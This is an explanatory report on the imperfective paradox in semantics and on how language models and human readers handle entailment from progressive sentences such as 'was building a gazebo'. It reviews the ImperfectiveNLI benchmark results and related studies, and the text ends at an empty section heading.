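# Do language models' inference errors come from faulty logic or strong priors? Evidence from entailment tests on unfinished and cancelled events

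## What does it mean for a conclusion to follow from a text?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system reads both and gives the pair a label. The hypothesis "The carpenter built a gazebo" does not follow from the premise "The carpenter was building a gazebo", because the premise would also be true if the carpenter ran out of money after laying the floor and never finished. Carpenters usually finish the gazebos they start, but that only makes the hypothesis likely. The example comes from Ma and Miyao's *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether language models distinguish between an event that was in progress and one that was completed. Its test, ImperfectiveNLI, consists of pairs like this one.

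A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. We can test this by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. If no such situation is possible, the label is entailment. If the two sentences cannot both be true, the label is contradiction. For example, the premise contradicts the hypothesis if it continues "but a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on", provided both sentences are about the same gazebo. Otherwise the label is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Ma and Miyao gave their models the three labels as "True", "False" and "Unknown".

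These definitions do not involve probability. Even if nineteen in twenty carpenters finish their gazebos, the one who doesn't is a counterexample, so the label stays neutral. Entailment can also hold between sentences that nobody should believe, as "The boy was running on the moon" entails "The boy ran on the moon". Judging what must be true given a text is different from judging what is probably true, and a reader can be very good at one and poor at the other.

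This matters for language models because they learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. That training may teach a model what the words "was building" commit a speaker to, in which case its label will depend on the wording of the premise. It also gives the model a prior, meaning the probability it assigns to an outcome before it takes the given text into account. Ma and Miyao suspect that the prior leans towards success. They argue that writers tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome and often imply that somebody reached it, so finished projects would be over-represented in the training text.

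A model can also use a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right label without the model having to work out what the premise entails. One such rule is "If the text mentions an action, the action happened". For the premise "The boy was running in the park" and the hypothesis "The boy ran in the park", the correct label is entailment. A model could reach that label by working out what the premise entails, by applying the shortcut, or by relying on any sensible prior about boys in parks, and its score would be the same in each case. Most earlier computational work on the subject tried to show that a model can sort verbs into the right grammatical classes, but as Ma and Miyao point out, good classification does not guarantee good inference. A test can distinguish these methods only if it includes sentences on which they lead to different labels.

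### Running, and building a house

Philosophers of language have long discussed such sentences. In 1957 Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes by how what they describe unfolds in time. The two that matter most here are activities, such as running or pushing a cart, and accomplishments, such as drawing a circle or crossing a street. The other two are states (*know*) and achievements (*recognise*).

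In a passage quoted in Parsons (1989), *The Progressive in English*, Vendler distinguished pushing a cart from drawing a circle by imagining that the action stops in the next moment. Someone who stops pushing a cart has still pushed it, but someone who stops drawing a circle may not have drawn one. A circle has to be finished, whereas it makes no sense to talk of finishing pushing a cart.

Linguists call a description telic if it has a built-in endpoint and atelic if it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives a test for the difference. Telic descriptions go with "in an hour" ("Sam wrote a letter in an hour"), and atelic ones go with "for an hour" ("Sam swam for an hour"). Both sentences sound wrong if the two phrases are swapped. The test also shows that telicity depends on the object and sometimes the subject, as well as the verb. *Drink wine*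 is atelic, while *drink a bottle of wine* is telic. *Arrive* normally describes an instant, but "Visitors arrived all night" is acceptable English. A system that only memorised a list of telic verbs would therefore get some ordinary sentences wrong.

Telicity concerns the kind of event, but a speaker also chooses how to present the event. The simple past ("built") presents it as a single whole, while the past progressive ("was building") presents it as under way. English marks the progressive with an auxiliary and *-ing*, while Russian uses different verb forms for the contrast. Peter *pisal* ("was writing") a letter when a telephone call interrupted him, but he *napisal* ("wrote") the letter that he then took to the post office.

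### The imperfective paradox

Put the two distinctions together and an asymmetry appears. Write PROG(φ) for the progressive of an event description φ, and ⊨ for "entails", with both sides in the past tense. Then:

PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a house) ⊭ build a house

If somebody was running, they ran, but if somebody was building a house, it does not follow that they built one. The linguist David Dowty named this the imperfective paradox. Zucchi (2021), in *Progressive*, observes that it is not a real paradox, because no apparently valid argument leads from apparently true premises to an apparently false conclusion. The puzzle is about meaning, namely how "Mozart was finishing the Requiem" can be true when at no time is it true that Mozart finished the Requiem. Aristotle noticed something similar in the *Metaphysics*, where he remarks that we see and have seen at the same time, but do not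 at the same time learn and have learnt.

The puzzle has lasted because the obvious theories of the progressive, which Parsons reviews, give wrong results. Dana Scott and Richard Montague proposed that a progressive sentence is true at a time *t* if the plain sentence is true at every moment of some open interval around *t*. An interval around now includes moments before now. So if Samantha is building a house, then "Samantha builds a house" was already true a moment ago, and she has therefore built one. Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee repaired this in 1972 by judging sentences over stretches of time rather than at instants. On their rule, "Mary is building a house" is true at noon if noon falls inside some longer interval over which Mary builds a house. This no longer implies that she has already built the house, but it does imply that she will finish it. If lightning strikes Mary with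 the walls half up, the rule implies that she was never building a house.

The inference from "was running" to "ran" is the easier one to explain. Activities have what semanticists call the subinterval property, which means that an activity that goes on over an interval also goes on over every sufficiently large part of it. A boy who ran from three o'clock to four also ran from ten past three to twenty past. If he is stopped at any point in the middle, he has already done some running, which is all that "ran" requires. The parts must be sufficiently large because a hundredth of a second is too short to count as a run. Building a house does not have this property. A builder who takes two years to build a house does not build a house in each week of those years. She pours the foundations in one week and hangs doors in another.

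### Inertia worlds

Dowty's solution became the standard starting point. Ma and Miyao credit it to his 1977 paper, but Varasdi (2017), in *Worlds, Events, and Inertia*, distinguishes two theories. In 1977 Dowty treated the progressive as a possibility operator, which required only that the event reach completion in some suitable continuation of the present. His 1979 book introduced inertia worlds and required the event to reach completion in all of them. The 1977 requirement is too weak. While a fair coin is in the air, it lands heads in some continuations and tails in others, so the 1977 theory makes both "the coin is coming up heads" and "the coin is coming up tails" true, though speakers accept neither.

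The theory of 1979 uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. The inertia worlds for a given moment match the actual world up to and including that moment. After it they develop in the way most compatible with what has happened so far, with nothing out of the ordinary. The rule is then:

PROG(φ) is true at an interval *i* in a world *w* if and only if there is an interval *i′* that contains *i* and continues past its end, such that φ is true at *i′* in every inertia world for *i* and *w*.

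For the carpenter at ten in the morning, the inertia worlds are those that are just like ours until ten and then proceed as one would expect. In all of them, he builds a gazebo over an interval that starts before ten and ends later. So "The carpenter is building a gazebo" is true at ten, and "The carpenter was building a gazebo" is true from then on. In the actual world, a storm arrives at noon and wrecks the frame, and he never builds the gazebo. The past progressive is still true because it only requires him to finish in the inertia worlds, and the actual world is not one of them.

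The same rule, combined with the subinterval property, explains why "the boy was running" entails "the boy ran". If the boy was running at some past interval, then in every inertia world he runs over a longer interval that contains it. By the subinterval property, he also runs over the original interval in those worlds. Since the inertia worlds are identical to the actual world through that interval, he ran in the actual world too. The argument does not extend to completing a gazebo, because the completion comes after that interval, when the actual world may differ from the inertia worlds.

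Even for accomplishments, the progressive entails that some of the activity took place. Dowty analysed "Mary draws a circle" into an activity (Mary draws) that causes a result (a circle comes into existence). Only the activity has the subinterval property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Mary was drawing a circle" therefore entails that Mary drew, but not that she drew a circle. Likewise, the carpenter certainly did some building, so when the correct answer to the gazebo question is "Unknown", it is unknown only whether the work was completed.

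On Dowty's account, if we add the premise that nothing unusual happened, it does follow that the gazebo was finished. A person or language model that answers "True" may therefore have interpreted the progressive correctly but treated the actual world as an inertia world, an assumption that the text does not contain.

### Events that were never likely to succeed

Not everyone accepts that a true progressive implies anything about the normal course of events. Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal (2022), in *Modeling progress*, discuss a case from Andrea Bonomi in which a hundred boats set off in a round-the-world competition. A few days later a spokesman announces, "One hundred boats are circumnavigating the globe. Most of them will fail." His statement is acceptable and, in the circumstances, true. But for most of the boats the expected course of events ends in failure, so Dowty's rule makes his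 first sentence false.

A similar difficulty had come up earlier in an example about a pedestrian. A woman is crossing the street, and a truck is too close to stop in time. She was crossing the street when the truck hit her, although by then the normal course of events no longer took her to the other side. Portner (1998), in *The Progressive in Modal Semantics*, shows a fairly natural way to fix this, which is to tie normality to a single event rather than to the whole state of the world. Only the woman's walking then has to proceed normally, and the truck can be ignored. The same fix is hard to apply to the boats, because the reasons they are unlikely to arrive are largely internal to the voyage. An even harder case is an undertrained runner who enters an ultramarathon knowing that he lacks the stamina to finish, and collapses near the sixteenth kilometre. Most of the people whom Nadathur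 and Bar-Asher Siegal consulted (they do not say how many) agreed that he was running an ultramarathon when he collapsed. Returning to Dowty's weaker "some continuation" does not help, since the runner does not reach the finish in any normal continuation.

Parsons had already proposed an account that does without other worlds. An event can *hold* at a time, meaning that it is in development, or *culminate* at a time. "Agatha crossed the street" means that there was a crossing of the street by Agatha and that it culminated at some past time. "Agatha was crossing the street" means only that the crossing held at some past time. Holding does not imply culminating, so the second sentence does not entail the first, whatever the event's chances of success. The account commits Parsons to unfinished objects. If Mary was building a house when lightning struck her, there must be a house that she was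 building. Parsons accepts this, and mentions the tourists in California who go to see the house that Jack London was building when he died, which consists of a foundation and parts of some walls. Fred Landman's example, which Zucchi repeats, is harder to accept on this account: God was creating the unicorn when he changed his mind, yet there is no unfinished unicorn.

Parsons also leaves it to intuition what makes a half-done activity a crossing or a house-building. Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal try to fill this gap. They suggest that knowing what "run an ultramarathon" means is partly knowing how such an event comes about, and they represent this knowledge as a causal model. In the model, the event's endpoint is a variable that depends on other conditions. Any set of conditions that is jointly enough to bring the endpoint about is a pathway to it, while some other sets are enough to rule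 it out. The progressive is true at a given time if at least one condition on some pathway holds, no pathway is complete, and no set that rules out the endpoint is complete.

The boats pass the test because they have set sail, have not got round, and can still carry on. The runner also passes until he collapses, though one may wonder why his poor stamina did not rule out finishing from the start. Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal reply that he passes as long as he can still make progress at the time in question, which he can for sixteen kilometres. "Maya is digging a hole to China" is infelicitous on this account because no pathway to such a hole exists.

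All of these theories leave open whether the carpenter finished the gazebo, so the choice between them doesn't matter for this example. They differ on how much expectation is part of the sentence's meaning. Dowty's rule includes a normal course of events that leads to a gazebo. On Parsons's account, or in a causal model, the premise means only that work of the right kind was under way, and any confidence that the carpenter finished has to come from what the reader knows about carpenters.

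The imperfective paradox is therefore a good place to look for the influence of a prior. "The boy was running in the park" and "The carpenter was building a gazebo" have similar grammar, and expectation favours "True" for both. They differ only in telicity, which makes "True" correct for the boy and "Unknown" correct for the gazebo. Answering "True" about the gazebo is over-completion, which means affirming that someone completed an event when the text does not entail it. An "Unknown" about the gazebo should count in a model's favour only if the same model answers "True" about the boy, because a model that answered "Unknown" to every progressive would also get the gazebo right. A cancellation clause, such as the one about the storm, makes over-completion a more serious error because the premise then rules out the expected outcome. Only experiments with people can settle whether ordinary readers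 would choose "Unknown" for the gazebo sentence without that clause. Over-completion alone also does not show why a model made the error. The model may be unable to distinguish building a gazebo from running in a park, or it may distinguish them and still answer according to what usually happens to gazebos.

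## How is the difference tested, and what did the models answer?

A minimal pair is two test items that differ in only one respect, so any difference in the answers must come from it. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, contrast swimming in a lake, which has no built-in endpoint (atelic), with swimming across it, which does (telic). If Anna was swimming in the lake, then she swam in the lake. If she was swimming across the lake, that doesn't necessarily mean she swam across it, because she may have turned back halfway. The swimmer, verb and lake are the same in both cases, so the endpoint must account for the difference.

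### Four groups of sentences

For ImperfectiveNLI, Ma and Miyao chose 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs and wrote two premises for each. One premise describes the event in the progressive and leaves the outcome open, while the other also mentions an interruption. The hypothesis always states the same event in the simple past. This makes 400 items in four groups of 100.

| Group | Verb and premise | Example premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
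|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Telic, cancelled | The premise of group C, plus a clause in which a storm wrecks the unfinished frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |
| B | Atelic, interrupted | The premise of group D, continued: "but it started to hail" | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| C | Telic, open | The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
| D | Atelic, open | The athletes were running on the track | The athletes ran on the track | True |

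Groups C and D contain the imperfective paradox in its plain form. Groups A and B add an interruption, which changes the correct label for the gazebo but not for the athletes, because athletes who are interrupted while running have still run.

Each item in group A forms a minimal pair with an item in group C, because the two differ only in the cancellation clause. The same is true of B and D. The paradox depends on comparing C with D, but their items are less closely matched. A carpenter building a gazebo differs from athletes running on a track in subject, verb and setting as well as in telicity. Ma and Miyao therefore rely on averages over 100 verbs of each kind, and those averages isolate telicity only if the two lists are otherwise similar.

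In the published lists, most of the telic verbs normally take an object (*bake*, *repair*, *devour*), while many of the atelic ones do not (*laugh*, *snore*, *rain*). A model could therefore do fairly well by answering "Unknown" whenever the verb has an object, even if it could not tell which events have an endpoint. That strategy would not work on pairs such as *swim in a lake* and *swim across a lake*.

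Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The telic list classes *catch* and *locate* as accomplishments, though in Vendler's scheme they would normally count as achievements, which happen at an instant. The list also includes *sweep* and *mop*, but someone who was sweeping the floor when the telephone rang has arguably swept it. Telicity depends on the whole phrase, so a list of verbs cannot settle such cases. A careful reader might disagree with the answer key on a handful of items, which matters more for a model that gets 91 out of 100 right than for one that gets 2.

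### Who wrote the items, and who checked them?

Google's language model Gemini helped write the premises and hypotheses from templates, and people then verified them. The templates keep the grammar uniform. They also pair subjects with tasks they would typically complete, such as a carpenter building a gazebo. If prior expectations affect the answers, such sentences probably show the effect near its strongest. The published design does not vary how likely the subject is to succeed, so it does not test whether the same models would answer differently if a toddler were building the gazebo.

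Ma and Miyao then recruited three native English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies. The raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Is the sentence grammatically correct? (average score 4.63)
- Does it sound natural? (4.53)
- Is its meaning clear and logical? (4.46)

Two raters' scores for the same sentence were within one point of each other 98.2% of the time on average. Such high agreement is expected when almost all the scores are fours and fives, but the scores are still good evidence that the sentences are readable English.

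The ratings are not evidence about the labels, because nobody asked the raters whether "The carpenter built a gazebo" follows from "The carpenter was building a gazebo". The labels come from the semantic theory, and Ma and Miyao acknowledge that ordinary readers may judge differently. An "error" on this test is therefore an answer that differs from the theory's account of what the sentence entails.

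### The "strict logician" prompt

Ma and Miyao wanted the models to judge entailment rather than likelihood, so they told each model in the prompt that it was a strict logician. It could answer "True" only if the hypothesis had to be true given the premise alone, and it could not make common-sense assumptions. The premise and hypothesis came next, and the model had to reply with only one of the three words.

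They call this setting zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. They also tried three prompts that give a linguistic rule or ask the model to reason before giving the label, and got rather different results.

Under these instructions, answering "True" about the gazebo is an error even if the model took the question to be about likelihood. The model may have failed to follow the instructions, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the progressive. A useful control would have been to ask the same models which hypotheses were *probably* true. Identical answers to both questions would show that the word "must" had no effect. Ma and Miyao did not report such a comparison.

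The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the word with the highest probability. This makes the results reproducible, but the scores don't show how close each decision was. If one model gives "True" a probability of 51% and "Unknown" 49%, while another gives "True" 99%, both will answer "True" and get the same score.

### What would different kinds of answerer say?

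We can see what the four groups are able to reveal by working out how some imaginary answerers would do.

The first reasons faithfully from the text. The second applies the rule "If somebody was V-ing, then they V-ed" to every verb. The third distinguishes activities from accomplishments but assumes that people reach their goals unless the text says otherwise. The last answers "Unknown" to every item.

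| Answerer | A (False) | B (True) | C (Unknown) | D (True) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons faithfully | False | True | Unknown | True | 100% |
| Turns every "was V-ing" into "V-ed" | True | True | True | True | 50% |
| Assumes that goals are reached | False | True | True | True | 75% |
| Doubts everything | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25% |

(The labels in brackets are the correct ones.)

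The answerer with the crude rule and the one with the optimistic assumption both say "True" to every item in groups C and D, although the first ignores the kind of event and the second understands it. Their answers can differ only on group A, where the storm gives the second a reason to say "False". If the optimistic assumption is strong enough to outweigh the storm, the two give the same answers on all 400 items.

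The test also cannot distinguish a model that uses the crude rule from one that answers "True" to everything. Both would get the same score, because every item has a past progressive in the premise and the matching simple past in the hypothesis. A few items with an unrelated hypothesis, such as "The carpenter sold a horse", would have told the two apart.

### Two measures

The main measure is the teleological bias rate, or TBR. "Teleological" means directed at a goal, and "teleological bias" is Ma and Miyao's name for a tendency to assume that goal-directed actions succeed. For group C, the rate is just the share of items that the model labels "True":

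TBR_C = (number of "True" answers in group C) ÷ (number of items in group C)

A rate of 0 is ideal, and a rate of 1 means the model over-completed every time. Despite its name, the measure does not show what caused the answers. The crude rule in the table, for example, makes no use of goals, yet its TBR_C is 1.

The doubter gets a perfect 0, but it pays for this in group D, where it rejects inferences that are valid. That error is called over-rejection, and it means answering "Unknown" or "False" when the text entails the hypothesis. Ma and Miyao's second measure, the aspectual awareness gap, takes both errors into account:

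gap = (accuracy on group D) − TBR_C

"True" is the correct answer throughout group D, so accuracy there is the share of "True" answers. The gap is therefore how often a model answers "True" when it should, minus how often it answers "True" when it should not. The faithful reasoner gets 1 − 0 = 1, the crude rule gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the doubter gets 0 − 0 = 0. Somebody who ignored the sentences and answered "True" at random 70% of the time would on average get 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

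Take two of the real models. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 98 of the 100 running-type items "True", and also 98 of the 100 building-type items:

gap = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0.00

Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as ready to say "True" about running, but much less so about building:

gap = 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44

A gap near zero has at least two possible causes, so readers need to see the two scores it comes from to interpret it. Ma and Miyao make this point themselves, and add that the gap is easiest to interpret when accuracy on group D is high.

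### Seven models of similar size

Ma and Miyao tested seven models, all released before 2025, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. All seven models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests.

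These are the results with the strict logician prompt, from the least to the most successful:

| Model | Accuracy on C | TBR_C | Accuracy on D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
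| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

Six of the seven models had a TBR_C between 0.94 and 1.00, meaning that they almost always affirmed that the carpenter built the gazebo, or the equivalent. The same six all scored at least 0.97 on group D. A habit of answering "True" could explain both their success on running and their failure on building, so the group D scores alone are not good evidence that they reason well about events.

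The models almost never wrongly answered "False" in group C. Mistral did so on about 1% of the items, and for the other six models the proportion rounded to 0.00. So no model regularly took "was building" to mean that the carpenter failed to build the thing. When the models were wrong, they almost always treated the event as completed.

Ma and Miyao infer from the small gaps that most of the models probably used the rule "If Subject was V-ing, then Subject V-ed". They also say that the models have a teleological bias. A model following the rule would infer completion just as readily for an event with no goal, whereas a teleological bias applies specifically to events with goals. Groups C and D support both explanations equally, as the imaginary answerers showed, so the near-zero gaps can't decide between them. Results from group A and from different kinds of telic verb are relevant to that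 choice.

Qwen2.5-7B clearly did not apply the crude rule to every sentence, since it answered "Unknown" to 47 telic items and "True" to 97 atelic ones. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large. But the model still over-completed slightly more than half the time, so Ma and Miyao's description of "balanced performance" seems generous. It is better to say that something correlated with telicity affected its answers. That might be telicity itself or a cue such as the presence of an object.

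### Does size help?

Because Qwen2.5 did best, Ma and Miyao then tested five sizes of it, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with the same prompt.

| Qwen2.5 size | TBR_C | Accuracy on D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 14B | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 32B | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 72B | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The two largest models did far better than the three smaller ones. The 32B model correctly answered "Unknown" to 91 of the 100 open telic items and "True" to 92 of the 100 open atelic items. This text predictor from before 2025 had no special training on the paradox and no reminder of the linguistic rule, so its results are strong evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unable to do what the test requires.

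In Ma and Miyao's results, performance did not improve with every increase in model size, although they describe the relationship as monotonic. TBR_C worsened from 0.53 to 0.61 between 7B and 14B, and from 0.09 to 0.16 between 32B and 72B. They do note the slight fall in the gap at 72B, which they suggest may reflect saturation or an "optimization bottleneck".

These reversals, differences of 0.08 and 0.07, could easily come from the choice of verbs. With only 100 items in a group, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, according to a calculation made for this report that treats the verbs as a random sample. We therefore cannot conclude that the 14B model is either worse or better than the 7B one. The drop from 0.61 to 0.09 is too large for chance to reasonably explain.

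The paper also reports a correlation of −0.93 between size and TBR_C, with a p-value of 0.02. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a downward-sloping line. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if size and TBR_C were unrelated.) A recalculation from the paper's table gives −0.93 only when size is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. With the plain number of parameters, the recalculated correlation is −0.77 and the p-value rises to about 0.13. Logarithms are common in work on model size and probably the better choice, but a result that depends on them this much is fragile. Even a strong correlation would not make the relationship monotonic.

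They also claim that the ability emerges at a threshold, and call the improvement between 14B and 32B a "phase shift", by analogy with water suddenly freezing. The gap more than doubles there, from 0.37 to 0.83, but it grows by nearly as much between 1.5B and 7B, from 0.00 to 0.44. If that earlier jump is also a phase shift, there are two thresholds in a series of five models, which makes the idea of a threshold less convincing.

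Testing five sizes of one model family cannot establish a threshold. With nothing tested between 14B and 32B, a steep but gradual improvement would look the same as a sudden one. The scoring can also exaggerate a change. If the probability of answering "True" on most of the telic items fell from 55% in one model to 45% in a larger one, with the rest going to "Unknown", greedy decoding would switch the answer on those items from "True" to "Unknown". Ma and Miyao would need the underlying probabilities, and similar series from other families, to show that something new appears at 32B.

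The comparison between families suggests that model size explains only part of the variation in TBR_C. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 0.53, while three models with about 9 billion parameters had rates of 0.94 or more. Something in how developers trained the models must also matter, though the study does not identify it.

### Results from other tests

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is larger than any of these models and may have long behaved differently. Pruś and colleagues tested it on 44 verb phrases. They asked whether the truth of a sentence such as "I was boiling an egg" necessarily means that "I boiled an egg" is also true, and allowed only "Yes" or "No". They asked each question 100 times at each of three temperature settings, which control how random the choice of words is. The share of "Yes" answers gives a rough estimate of the probability that the model assigned to "Yes".

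When the premise contained no interruption, GPT-4 answered "Yes" 85% of the time for activities, 38% for accomplishments and 8% for achievements. (These are averages of the published results for each phrase, calculated for this report.) GPT-4 therefore distinguished substantially between the classes, which six of Ma and Miyao's seven models did not. The figures are not directly comparable with TBR_C, because the sentences are different and GPT-4 had no "Unknown" option. A "No" in this experiment means only that the inference is not guaranteed.

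The individual phrases are more revealing than the averages:

| Phrase, with no interruption | "Yes" answers from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| eat a strawberry | 94% |
| drink a pint of beer | 94% |
| peel a pineapple | 86% |
| peel an orange | 50% |
| boil an egg | 25% |
| build a house | 0% |
| write a novel | 0% |
| draw a circle | 0% |

Priors about what people usually finish seem to explain only some of these answers. People nearly always finish a strawberry but often abandon novels, and GPT-4 affirmed completion for the strawberry. Yet it never inferred that the circle was complete, even though drawing one takes a few seconds and rarely goes wrong. GPT-4 may have learned the accepted answers from linguistics texts, where circles and houses are stock examples of the paradox. This is only a guess, and for it to explain the 0% for "build a snowman", the model would need to have generalised beyond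 those exact examples.

GPT-4 also made the opposite error on some activities. It agreed only 25% of the time that "I was studying history" means "I studied history", and 34% of the time for the same inference with "enjoy your company". Pruś and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about language models in general from one model and 44 phrases.

Seven models from 2024 did considerably worse in an experiment with stories. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short narratives that linguists had written for studies of human readers. Each had one version with a completed event ("Lena ran down the stairs") and one with an unfinished event ("Lena was running down the stairs"). The models judged a statement of the result, either "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs", as "True", "False", "Both" or "Can't Decide". De Langis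 and colleagues repeated each question with 30 variations of the prompt so that the results would not depend on a single wording.

For completed events, the models gave the expected answer 88% of the time for the positive statement and 89% for the negative one. For unfinished events, those figures fell to 35% and 18%. When the events were taken out of their stories, accuracy on unfinished events rose for some models and fell for others, but stayed low.

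The study's expected answer after "Lena was running down the stairs" is that "Lena not downstairs" is true. By the definition of entailment, "Can't Decide" would be the better answer, because the sentence leaves open whether she got there. Human readers gave the expected answers only 61% and 71% of the time. However, this problem doesn't account for most of the models' unexpected answers. The models chose something other than "True" or "False" in only 9% of their responses. Even if all of those responses concerned unfinished events, about three-quarters of the unexpected answers would still have put Lena at the bottom of the stairs (calculated here from the published percentages).

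De Langis and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, including Qwen2 (the predecessor of Qwen2.5) at 7 and 72 billion parameters. They found no clear improvement with size in judging whether events were complete. This does not contradict Ma and Miyao's Qwen2.5 results outright, because the task and the models were different. But it does make it risky to conclude from those results that larger models understand the progressive.

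Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, gave six models an explicit "Unsure" option, which makes their experiment look closer to ImperfectiveNLI. They asked about the outcomes of five-sentence stories, for example whether "Sam was sleeping well" implies "Sam slept well". They scored each answer type with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of cases calling for that answer that it got right. The highest score for "Unsure" was 0.15, from GPT-4o when it did not see the story. Both Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.00 with and without the story.

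That suggests the models generally avoid leaving matters open, or at least can't do so in the right places. The experiment is hard to interpret as a test of the paradox, though. Sleeping is atelic, so on the usual theory "Sam was sleeping well" does entail "Sam slept well". Vallurupalli and Ferraro were mainly interested in whether Sam achieved the goal of getting some sleep, and they took their correct labels from what happened in the stories. A model given the two sentences without the story doesn't have that information, so its score partly reflects how well it predicts the plot.

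### Newer models

Ma and Miyao published their study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but the rates of 0.94 and above come from six small models from before 2025, tested with one prompt. There appears to be no published test of this inference on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, or on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The size series gives some reason to expect that such models would over-complete less often than the 7B to 9B models did.

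## Do people draw the conclusions that the test marks as correct?

Nobody appears to have published human answers to ImperfectiveNLI's 400 questions. Ma and Miyao write in their introduction that people make these distinctions intuitively, but they later warn that ordinary readers may not agree with the theory's labels, and the evidence supports that warning.

How people answer matters because "the model made an error" can mean two things. It can mean that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, which is a claim about logic, or that the model misunderstood a sentence that competent speakers understand, which is a claim about speakers. If most native speakers would also say that the carpenter built the gazebo, a model that agrees with them may have learned ordinary English quite well and failed only at strict logic. The two claims overlap, because a theory of the English progressive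 is a theory of what English speakers mean by it. If speakers persistently disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

### What 108 people said about 48 phrases

In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) tested native English speakers recruited through Prolific. They analysed answers from 108 of the 120 recruits, excluding those who failed the screening or the attention checks. For each phrase, they asked the question they later put to GPT-4, for example, whether "I was boiling an egg" necessarily means "I boiled an egg". People answered on a slider between "No" and "Yes" to show how sure they were, and could tick a box if a sentence made no sense.

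The phrases came from the linguistics literature, from a database of everyday events and from the researchers' own variations. Every sentence had "I" as its subject, so a difference between two phrases could not be due to a carpenter in one and a toddler in the other. Two experts classified the phrases in advance. They disagreed at first about six of the 48, which the study calls contested. The results for the other 42 were as follows (the "Split" column is calculated here from the published counts):

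| Kind of phrase | Answer in theory | Mostly "Yes" | Split | Mostly "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelic (12 phrases) | Yes | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Accomplishments (20) | No | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Achievements (10) | No | 2 | 5 | 3 |

People strongly agreed with the theory about atelic phrases, accepting for example that if I was listening to music, I listened to music. But they clearly gave the theory's answer for only four of the 30 telic phrases (*write a novel*, *find a parking spot*, *reach the summit* and *return home*), which did not include the standard textbook example, *build a house*.

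"Split" here means that the answers clustered towards both ends of the slider, with many people fairly sure of "Yes" and many others fairly sure of "No". An average would have put such a phrase near the middle, as if everybody were undecided.

Telicity predicts "No" for all 30 telic phrases, so it cannot explain why people treated them differently. The distinction between events that take time and events that happen at an instant (achievements) does not explain it either, since all three patterns appeared in both groups. Achievements did get fewer "Yes" answers, but some of them sound odd in the progressive ("I was reaching the summit"), which may have pushed people towards "No". The experts' initial disagreements did not predict the public's either. Most people said "Yes" to *mix the ingredients* and *shuffle the cards*, although the experts had initially disagreed about both.

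### Imagining how the action might fail

Pruś and colleagues suggest that people answer by trying to imagine the action starting but never finishing. This is easy for a novel, because unfinished novels are common. It takes more effort for a strawberry, and most people said that "I was eating a strawberry" implies "I ate a strawberry". One participant described the method as "weighing up the probability" that the person would complete the action. That method relies on a prior, even though participants had just read the word "necessarily".

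The same idea can explain the one atelic phrase that divided people, *enjoy your company*. Somebody who says "I was enjoying your company until you offended me" may well deny, looking back, that they enjoyed it.

People can also answer "Yes" without guessing the outcome. Another participant explained that some actions count as done only once they are complete, which is close to the textbook view, but still answered "Yes" for *walk up a mountain*. Some speakers accept "I walked up a mountain, but only halfway". For them, the simple past doesn't require reaching the summit, so "I was walking up a mountain" entails "I walked up a mountain". A person who answers "Yes" for this reason has reasoned correctly from a weaker reading of the hypothesis than the theory assumes.

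So people who answer "Yes" about a telic phrase may expect the action to succeed, or they may not think that the past tense requires success. The researchers could not tell which from the 2024 survey, because they did not ask people how likely each action was to be finished or what "walked up a mountain" required.

A different kind of experiment suggests that native speakers distinguish telic events, such as peeling a tangerine, from atelic ones, such as pushing a chair, even if their answers to yes-or-no questions don't always show it. In *The Imperfective Paradox in a Second Language*, Rastelli showed video clips to 99 adult learners of Italian and asked them *when* an event was complete, instead of whether it was. Native speakers' responses differed between the two kinds of event, but those of beginner and intermediate learners did not.

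### Adding the interruption

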